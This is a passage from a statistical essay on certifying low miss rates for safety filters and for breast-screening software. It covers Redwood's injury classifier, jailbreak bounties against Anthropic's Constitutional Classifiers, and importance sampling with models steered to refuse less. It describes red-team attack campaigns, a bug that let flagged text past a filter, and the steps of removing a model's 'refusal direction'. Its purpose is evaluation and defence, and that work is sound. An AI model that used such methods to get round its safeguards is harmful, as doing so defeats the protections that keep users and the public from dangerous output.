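These counts are enough to certify a miss rate of at most 0.3% for three of the four classifiers, but not 0.1%. Certifying a limit of 0.1% with two misses would require about 6,300 injuries, or 257,000 random snippets at this prevalence.

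With so few misses, a handful of wrong labels could also change the result. If the labellers had overlooked five injuries that the classifier let through, counting them would raise the observed miss rate from 0.08% to 0.29%. The misses were mild, though. The final classifier's two misses were a remark that a character had not looked well and an indirect reference to someone's death.

### Why regeneration needs its own failure rate

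The last column differs from the miss rate because the system keeps trying until a sentence passes. Suppose that a share h of the continuations of some prompt contain an injury, and that the classifier has miss rate m and false alarm rate f. The share of accepted sentences with an injury is then

hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f))

For a typical prompt this is tiny. But suppose 99% of continuations of a prompt about a battlefield contain an injury, and the classifier's error rates are the same as on other prompts. The classifier would then accept only 0.8% of attempts, and nearly 10% of the sentences it accepted would contain an injury. The chance that the system outputs a sentence with an injury would be about 5.5% with up to 100 attempts, compared with 0.08% with a single attempt.

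Ziegler and colleagues allowed for this by weighting each test snippet. They estimated the share of continuations of the snippet's prompt that the classifier accepted, and set the weight to 1 divided by that share. If the classifier accepted 1 in 100 continuations of a prompt, a snippet from that prompt counted 100 times as much as one from a prompt whose continuations were all accepted.

The intervals in the table come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed data to see how much the estimate varies. It cannot add failures absent from that data. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the intervals are probably too narrow, because the sample may have left out a few misses with high weights. One such miss with a weight of 100 would raise the estimate for the final classifier from 0.0022% to about 0.1%.

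### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training means looking for inputs that a model gets wrong and training the model on them. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe, at first by hand and later with software that suggested wording changes. Another language model paraphrased some of the hand-written examples. Together these methods added 18,910 training examples.

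The clearest effect was on the time a contractor needed to find a new failure:

| Method | Baseline classifier (95% interval) | Final classifier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the software | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

The test showed no improvement on ordinary prompts, and it was too small to show a moderate one. Distinguishing a miss rate of 0.08% from one of 0.04% would take roughly 58,000 injuries per classifier, assuming separate samples and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

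The Redwood team later wrote that its first announcement had been too positive. It had hoped for a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but the result fell well short. Random sampling still found failures, and a team member needed only about 40 minutes to construct a blatant one. The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would help it resist those contractors without making it much better at recognising injuries. The team thought that larger models and more frequent retraining might have done better, so it did not conclude that adversarial training fails.

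In ordinary use, an injury appeared in about 1 of 45,000 outputs, but someone looking for a failure could find one in under half an hour. Nobody could have predicted that search time from the random test.

### Constitutional Classifiers

People attack real chatbots in the same way. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on the great majority of questions in some field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained filters to stop universal jailbreaks. A language model wrote the training examples, guided by a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One classifier checked the user's prompt, and a second checked the reply as the chatbot wrote it and could stop it partway.

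Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful method. About 183 participated actively, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The participants submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, but nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level.

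That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to *constitutional classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, this increase was not statistically significant. The new version added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

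This version had the low refusal rate, but it was tested only with automated attacks. The human attackers spent their thousands of hours on a different filter, which refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation had produced one universal jailbreak.

### A cheap first stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the safeguard's successor. Its classifiers read the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. Reading both took more computing, so they split the work into two stages. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead only to a second check.

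*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a layer that used little compute quickly dismissed most of the negative examples.

In the first two-stage version, the first classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a stronger one. The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger one, so the whole system used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the stronger classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that. The final version replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot already computes while writing its reply. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic estimates that this filter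 adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the chatbot.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would send about 55,000 to the stronger classifier, which would refuse 500 and release the rest. The refusal rate includes any harmful requests that the filter rightly refused, and it doesn't measure how many harmful requests got through.

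### What the red-teamers found

In red-teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The table compares four versions. A serious failure is an attack method that got answers to more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The last column gives exact 95% intervals, calculated as if every attempt were an independent trial.

| System | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts |
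|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is much less certain because all four intervals overlap. Even if the first and last systems were equally easy to break, the last would have had about a 15% chance of at most one of their 14 combined failures. The comparison was also uneven because Cunningham and colleagues changed half of the test questions and the reward scheme between campaigns, and the four systems did not all protect the same chatbot.

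Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Measured against that version, the reduction is smaller.

Nobody in the bug bounty found a method that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the earlier system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, so a bounty can end without anyone finding a universal jailbreak that exists.

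### Why hours of attack are not independent draws

The rule of three does not apply to these results because it requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, which red-teaming does not provide. If it did apply, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would give an upper 95% limit on the rate of one per 1,576 hours.

Attackers choose their inputs, so a campaign includes only the attacks its participants thought of, and the next attacker may think of a different one.

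Attackers also learn from refusals. Suppose someone makes 10,000 unsuccessful attempts, works out where the filter is weak, and succeeds on the next one. The observed success rate is about 0.01%, but the attempt after that may have a nearly 100% chance of success, because the attacker can repeat the method. Others can copy it too. A low average failure rate over past attempts therefore doesn't limit the filter's failure rate after someone finds a weakness.

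Jawad and colleagues could certify prompted guardrails only because they tested them on a fixed collection of attacks.

One could instead treat each person as a trial. If none of 183 active participants succeeded, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of such people who would succeed is 1.6%. This is more defensible because what one participant learns affects only their own result, as long as participants do not share ideas. The bound applies to people recruited in the same way who spend about as long on the task (26 hours on average). It is a weak guarantee for a public chatbot. Even if only 1 attacker in 1,000 could succeed, 1,000 independent attackers would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and one may be enough if the method spreads.

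Part of the risk lies outside the classifiers. In the 2025 prototype, an error in the surrounding software let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, which at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak when it was reported. A bound on the classifier's miss rate would not have covered this error.

### Effort as a separate kind of evidence

Defenders of red-teaming can reply that it measures how much work it takes to find a failure and was never meant to estimate a failure rate. For deliberate misuse, the amount of work is often more useful to know than the rate, since an attacker who needs 100 hours may give up or turn to another source.

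A successful attack sets a firm upper limit on the effort required. The person who found the one serious failure of the final Anthropic system reported spending 30 hours on it, so 30 hours can be enough. A campaign with no success is weaker evidence, since it only suggests that the effort required is high for people with similar skills and tools. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, but this doesn't mean that an attacker needs that long, because people who found nothing spent most of those hours.

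Cunningham and colleagues also point out that 30 hours was the longest time to a first serious failure among the four systems. This is weak evidence, because the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be shorter than a single one, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

The effort needed to break a filter also depends on attackers' tools and rewards. Redwood's software cut the time to break the final injury filter from 44 minutes to 26 without any change to the filter. Anthropic's participants in 2025 could earn a reward with answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for anything better, which makes the safeguard look stronger than it is. However, they also learned which of their answers met that standard, which real attackers usually could not, and this makes the safeguard look weaker than it is.

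Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection helps when a harmful project has many steps. Their most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of a full answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration. With a universal jailbreak, the steps would be far from independent, because it would unlock nearly all of them together.

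Sharma and colleagues expect people to find new weaknesses, so they recommend watching for new jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. Making a filter harder to break then helps partly because it gives the developer time to respond.

### Regenerating or referring to a person

Regeneration and human review suit different tasks. When a replacement is as good as the original, discarding every doubtful text is safer and cheaper than sending it to reviewers. In a million random snippets, for example, about 24,460 would contain an injury, and the injury filter's classifier would pass 20 of them. If the other 24,440 went to reviewers who let through 1%, another 244 would reach readers, raising the system miss rate from 0.08% to about 1.1%. The reviewers would also have to read about 263,000 snippets, nine-tenths of them harmless.

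Human review is more useful than regeneration when the user needs a particular answer. If a pharmacist asks about a lethal dose, a regenerated reply that passes the filter by leaving out the number doesn't help. A reviewer could look at the context and release the original. Reviewers also label the texts they read, and the developer can use those labels to check the classifier and adjust its threshold. If the system only regenerates, the developer gets no labels and never learns how many of the discarded texts were harmless.

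Anthropic's system does neither, because the stronger classifier decides every case that the probe passes to it, and the user gets either the reply or a refusal. Automating this second check makes it practical to recheck 55,000 of every million exchanges, which would be a heavy load for human reviewers.

An operator could also combine the two destinations by allowing a few attempts at regeneration and then referring the prompt to a person. For the battlefield prompt, stopping after five attempts instead of 100 would cut the chance of outputting an injury from 5.5% to 0.4%. The lower limit would also help against attackers, because a system that tries 100 times gives each malicious request 100 chances to get something past the classifier.

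## Breast screening: three-way sorting for a rare disease

In breast screening, radiologists check the examinations that software clears as well as those it refers to them. Later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. The German programme finds cancer in about 6 of every 1,000 women screened. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague, and the group decides whether to recall her for more tests.

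Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Software from the company Vara sorted their examinations into three groups:

- Examinations with low scores had the label "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone read them.
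- Examinations with very high scores could trigger an alert. It appeared only if the radiologist had judged the examination unsuspicious, and it marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look.
- The remaining examinations had no label, which amounts to an abstention.

Radiologists still read every examination labelled normal, but spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 seconds for unlabelled examinations and 99 seconds for those that triggered an alert.

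### Thresholds chosen for workload

Vara set the two thresholds on older screening data so that about 60% of examinations would be labelled normal and 1.5% would trigger an alert. This fixes the share of examinations in each group but puts no limit on missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, lists a simulation that took the same approach, with a cutoff chosen in advance to exclude about half of all examinations.

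An earlier study of Vara's approach, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), set the lower threshold so that a chosen share of known cancers in the validation data scored above it. The table shows how many examinations the software then correctly labelled normal on two test sets, one from the same screening sites and one from new sites.

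| Known cancers above the threshold | Labelled normal, same sites | Labelled normal, new sites |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| 97% | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| 98% | 50.5% | 53.1% |
| 99% | 42.1% | 44.5% |

Reducing the target miss rate from 3% to 1% therefore requires radiologists to read nearly a fifth of all examinations without a label. These targets are observed rates, with no margin for chance. For example, if 3% of 1,670 cancers fell below the threshold, the exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate would be 3.8%.

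Leibig and colleagues also simulated letting the software decide the clear cases without a radiologist. At the new sites, software that decided every case found 84.6% of cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of healthy women, while a single radiologist found 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. When the software decided only the cases with very low or very high scores and left the rest to the radiologist, the two together did better than the radiologist alone, finding 89.8% of cancers and clearing 94.3% of healthy women.

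These data include only cancers that radiologists found at screening. A threshold that keeps 97% of them may keep a much smaller share of the cancers that radiologists missed.

### Detection in practice

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with the software, so it was not a randomised trial. An examination counted in the software group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer, and both used it in 41% of that group. The software also scored the control group's examinations, but the programs radiologists used to report them did not show the results.

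| | Software group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Labelled normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| No label | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Triggered an alert | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, observed | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, observed | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment is needed because some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations labelled normal and then switched to another program for the rest, which gave the software group more of the easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues therefore weighted examinations according to the label and the radiologists who read them. After this adjustment, the software group's detection rate was 17.6% higher, with a 95% interval of 5.7% to 30.8%. The observed recall rate was higher with the software, so the finding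 that recalls did not increase depends on the adjustment.

In the software group, 3,959 examinations triggered an alert. Radiologists had already marked many of these as suspicious, so they saw only 2,233 alerts. They changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other reader might have caught some of them. The outcome of the 1,156 rejected alerts will be known only after follow-up.

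A higher detection rate does not necessarily mean that fewer dangerous cancers were missed. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive.

### Cancers among examinations labelled normal

Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations labelled normal in the two groups. That is 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found at screening, with an exact 95% upper limit of 2.0%. The software therefore did not meet a 1% limit even on the cancers that people could find. The upper limit is only a guide because Vara updated the models three times during the study, so the 45 misses did not all come from one fixed classifier.

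Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal. Reading work would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. The detection benefit hardly changes because the calculation removes only the 20 cancers that radiologists found among these examinations in the software group. It cannot account for cancers that nobody found, which anyone certifying the error rate would need to count.

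Most of the missing information has to come from interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected about 70% of cancers in 2011–2016. If that share also applied to PRAIM, another 1,235 or so cancers would appear later among the women screened. If the software had labelled a tenth of these normal, its miss rate would rise from 1.6% to 4.1%, and if it had labelled a third normal, to 11%.

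Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine interval cancers after two to three years. Vara's summary of the study, *PRAIM*, gives no interval-cancer figures, and no follow-up results appear to have been published by October 2026.

### Which later diagnoses count as misses

A cancer diagnosed a year after screening may have been invisible on the mammogram, or may not yet have existed. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in 69%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewers judged 17% of 46 cases to be clear misses and 41% to be truly negative, and saw faint signs in the rest.

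A certificate must therefore state whether it covers all cancers or only those visible at screening. Counting only visible cancers is a fairer test of the software, but reviewers who know that a woman later had cancer may see signs that no one could reasonably have acted on. Follow-up can also undercount misses, because a slow-growing cancer may go unnoticed until the next screening and then count as a success.

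### Interval cancers in the MASAI trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports follow-up results from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without software. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, so the software never cleared an examination by itself.

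| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's goal was to show that the software did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. It succeeded, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This result supports replacing one of the two readers for low-scoring examinations, but it does not certify a low miss rate, because about one cancer in five still appeared after a negative screening.

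The increase in the share of cancers found at screening also looks larger than the reduction in missed cancers. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers with the software and 260 without it. If they had found 340 with no reduction in interval cancers, the share found at screening would still have been about 78.5%. About 70% of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers detected. Some of these would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

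### How many women a 1% limit would need

To certify that the software labels at most 1% of cancers normal, a tester needs at least 299 cancers, none of them labelled normal. A more realistic test would allow some misses. If it used about 1,940 cancers and allowed at most 12 misses, software with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass about four times in five. The table converts these cancer counts into numbers of women screened, using both PRAIM's detection rate and an estimate that adds the 30% of cancers found later.

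| Cancers counted | Cancers per 1,000 women | Women for 299 cancers | Women for 1,940 cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 6.2 | 48,000 | 311,000 |
| Found at screening or before the next one | 8.9 | 34,000 | 218,000 |

The first row needs more women because it leaves out cancers that appear later. This omission also makes it a weaker test. The estimate of 8.9 per 1,000 is plausible because studies in the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reported 7.1 to 12.2 per 1,000 with interval cancers included.

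Screening programmes have enough patients for either test. Science News' *AI helps doctors detect more breast cancer in the largest real-world study* reports that about 3 million women take part in the German programme each year. By comparison, if 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, finding 1,940 harmful outputs by random sampling means labelling about 19.4 million.

Testing more women would not help at PRAIM's threshold, however, because the observed miss rate was already above 1%. Vara would have to lower the threshold so that the software labels fewer examinations normal. It could test the new threshold without waiting years, by scoring stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known. Vara (2026) describes such a test set, with 2,105 cancers found at screening and 2,396 interval cancers. Interval cancers are a much larger share of this set than of all cancers in the programme,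 so a tester should bound the miss rate for each kind separately and weight the two bounds by how common each kind is in the programme.

### Cancers that software and radiologists both miss

The system's miss rate equals the software's miss rate times the reviewers' average miss rate only if the cancers that the software misses are no harder than usual for the reviewers to detect. Several studies suggest that they are harder.

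Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms already marked by another radiologist or by software. These second readers missed 13 of the 316 cancers that the first reader had found (4%) and 32 of the 52 that the first reader had missed (62%). Both readers missed the cancer 8.7% of the time, compared with the 1.7% expected if they had made errors independently at the same rates. These counts combine human and software first readers and include repeated readings of the same 95 cancers, so they give only a rough estimate of how much a radiologist's errors depend on the software's.

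This pattern could have two causes. Some cancers are hard to see, and a missing mark may persuade the second reader that nothing is there. The first cause would remain even if the software's results were hidden. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, quotes Sarah Verboom, whose team found that radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where its software was uncertain. An abstaining system refers those same examinations to radiologists.

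Better software may not remove the overlap. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software used in MASAI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or could not see at screening.

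### How the label changes a radiologist's judgment

Radiologists also change correct decisions to match the software. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, first without software and then at least six weeks later with its scores and marks. With the software, they found 75% of the cancers, down from 81%. They found 16 cancers they had previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. They also raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%.

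The influence can be much stronger when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning, describes an experiment in which incorrect suggestions reduced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from about 80% to between 20% and 46%. The least experienced radiologists were affected most.

In PRAIM, the "normal" label was visible before reading began, so it could have had the same effect. Among examinations labelled normal, radiologists found 12.9 cancers per 100,000 in the software group and 23.3 in the control group, where they reported without Vara's viewer. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about 3% of the time. But radiologists sent nearly the same share of these examinations for discussion in both groups, 5.2% with the software and 5.1% without it, so there is little sign that the label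 made them less willing to raise a concern. Radiologists also chose which viewer to use, which may have left harder cases in the control group. Some may have seen the label in Vara's worklist before switching programs, which would make the comparison less reliable. PRAIM therefore does not settle whether the label led radiologists to miss cancers.

### Reading thousands of negative examinations

In the software group, radiologists found one cancer for every 7,745 examinations labelled normal, close to the running example's rate of 1 harmful output in 10,000. At the mean reading time of 39 seconds, one radiologist would spend about 84 hours on these examinations for each cancer found. Vara's viewer could also show the examinations labelled normal in a separate list, so a radiologist reading that list would expect to find nothing.

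Al-Bazzaz and colleagues provide some evidence that expectations matter. Without software, the study's radiologists found 81% of the cancers, with a false alarm rate of 33%. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had found 61% of the same cancers, with a false alarm rate of only 2%. The study's radiologists seem to have become readier to call something suspicious, rather than better at spotting cancer. The comparison is imperfect because different people did the two readings, and only the original radiologists had the women's histories.

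This result cannot show how many cancers a radiologist would miss when 1 in 7,745 examinations contains a cancer. A screening programme could measure that by adding known cancers to the normal list without telling radiologists which they are. Adding one for every 200 examinations would increase the reading work by 0.5%. It would also bring the share of cancers in the list close to that in ordinary screening, which might keep radiologists more alert. The measured miss rate would apply to a list with these added cancers, so the programme would have to keep adding them for the result to remain relevant.

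## Harmful outputs too rare to sample directly

The developer of a language model can run it as often as the budget allows, read the probability it assigns to each word, and alter it so that it misbehaves more often. Several recent methods use these abilities to estimate failure rates that would take millions of ordinary samples to observe. The estimates can't certify that a failure rate is low, because they set no guaranteed upper limit on the true rate.

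### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how often safety-trained models fail when somebody repeats a request. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so each request has one answer. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request using the model's own probabilities. An automatic judge classified the answers as harmful or not.

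| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column depends on the number of samples. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, 10,000 samples will include at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. A judge that wrongly marked 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would produce the same result, so some of the increase may come from the judge. A request with no harmful answer in 10,000 samples still has an upper 95% limit of 0.03% on its rate of harmful answers, and taking that many samples per request required more than three million answers per model.

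### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this work by drawing answers from a less safe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a fixed request, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The rate to estimate is

R = Σ p(x) h(x), summed over all possible answers

Suppose that the less safe version gives answer x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

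R = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

This is the average of w(x)h(x) over answers from the less safe version, where the weight w(x) is p(x)/q(x). The developer can therefore draw k answers from that version and calculate

estimate = (1/k) Σ w(xᵢ) h(xᵢ), summed over the k answers

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is R. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every harmful answer the original model could give.

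Suppose that a request has two kinds of harmful answer:

| Answer | Original model | Less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful, subtle | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | about 2 |

About 250 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The standard error is 4.5% of that rate. Reaching the same precision by sampling the original model directly would take about five million answers.

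Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

variance = (R²/k) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the less safe version's answers that are harmful. D measures how unevenly that version raises the probabilities of different harmful answers, and D is zero if the version multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.5 and D is zero, so the variance is R²/500. Making harmful answers more common reduces the first part, but it can increase the second if it favours some kinds of harm over others.

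### Building the less safe version

Angell and colleagues get their less safe version by steering, which means changing the numbers that a model computes internally (its activations) while it writes:

1. Run the model on harmful and harmless requests, and take the difference between its average activations on the two sets. This difference is the "refusal direction".
2. Partly remove that direction from the activations, so that the model refuses less often.
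3. Bring the result closer to the original model, by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens.
4. Choose the settings that work best on a tenth of the requests, and use them for all requests.

The third step matters because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the two models' probabilities differ by a factor of two on each of 20 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about a million. After the switch, both models give the same probabilities, so the weight stays fixed.

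Most estimates from 1,000 samples per request agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. They found similar reductions for flattery and invented facts, using 20 questions for each.

These tests provide little evidence about rarer harm. If direct sampling finds one harmful answer in 10,000, the exact 95% interval for the true rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so the reference rate could be wrong by a large factor. The comparison also excluded every request for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B.

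The method nevertheless produces estimates far below that range. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Confirming the first figure as an upper limit would take about 600 billion direct samples with no harmful answer. Another language model then reworded each request 25 times without trying to attack the target. The worst rewording of this question had an estimated rate of 0.15% for Phi-4 and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours overestimates, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produced harmful answers sooner. A very low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low when another user words the request differently.

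### Why an unbiased estimate can be far too low

Now suppose that the less safe version produces blunt harmful answers readily but almost never produces subtle ones, and that most of the original model's harmful answers are subtle:

| Answer | Original model | Less safe version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blunt | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Harmful, subtle | 0.00008 | 0.00001 | 8 |

The true rate is still 0.0001. A test of 500 samples has a 99.5% chance of containing no subtle harmful answer, and the estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single subtle answer adds 8/500 and raises the estimate to about 0.016, or about 160 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased. But a developer who repeated the test ten times would probably get ten similar results, all far too low.

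The observed weights don't indicate a problem, because the sample contains only blunt answers, which all have the same weight. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which monitors the spread of the weights during training. The weights in a sample can have a small spread even if the sample missed harmful answers with very large weights.

A developer could turn the estimate into a certificate by proving that no harmful answer has a weight above some number M. The original model's harmful rate would then be at most M times the less safe version's rate, which the exact binomial bound limits. In the first example, M is 0.0002. With 250 harmful answers among 500, the upper 95% limit for the less safe version is 53.8%, so the limit for the original model is 0.000108. For a real model, the proof would have to cover every harmful answer it could write, including kinds that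 nobody has thought of.

Mixing in the original model gives a provable but weak limit. If half of the answers come from the original model, q(x) is at least half of p(x), so the weight p(x)/q(x) cannot exceed 2. When none of 500 answers from this mixture is harmful, the limit is 1.2%, twice the limit from 500 direct samples. Angell and colleagues mix the probabilities token by token, which gives a much weaker limit because the factor of two applies to every token.

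Importance sampling can certify a lower limit on R, the true rate of harmful outputs. The estimate is never negative and its average is R, so by Markov's inequality it is 20 or more times R in at most 1 repetition in 20. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit on R with 95% confidence, if the judge's labels are correct. For example, an estimate of 0.0001 gives a lower limit of 0.000005. This could justify delaying a release, but approving one would require an upper limit.

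### Tests on events with known rates

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events by choosing ones whose rates they could calculate. In each case, the event is that a particular token appears somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step of an ordinary sample, the model gives the target token some probability, even if it then picks another token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate, so even samples without the token are informative. They measured rates as low as 10⁻⁹ this way. Measuring such a rate to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion samples.

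Iterative unalignment trains the model's weights to make a rare event more common, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. Each event needs its own training run of 38,400 samples. After training, 128 samples were enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true rate, averaged over 60 events with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷. For events with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method, including training, needed less than 1/800 as much computing as direct sampling. For a three-token sequence with a rate of 0.26%, it needed about 59 times as much as direct sampling.

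The factor of 15 describes past accuracy on small models and simple events, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a new event. A developer also could not check it for harmful answers, because the shortcut works only when the model's token probabilities directly give the chance of the event.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the less safe version altogether. Their method keeps a fixed number of partial answers and periodically copies the promising ones:

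1. Start many answers with the original model, and give each an equal weight.
2. After some tokens, group the partial answers by how likely they seem to become harmful.
3. Resample within each group so that all groups have about the same number of answers, and divide each group's total weight equally among its members.
4. Continue every answer with the original model, and repeat. At the end, add up the weights of the harmful answers.

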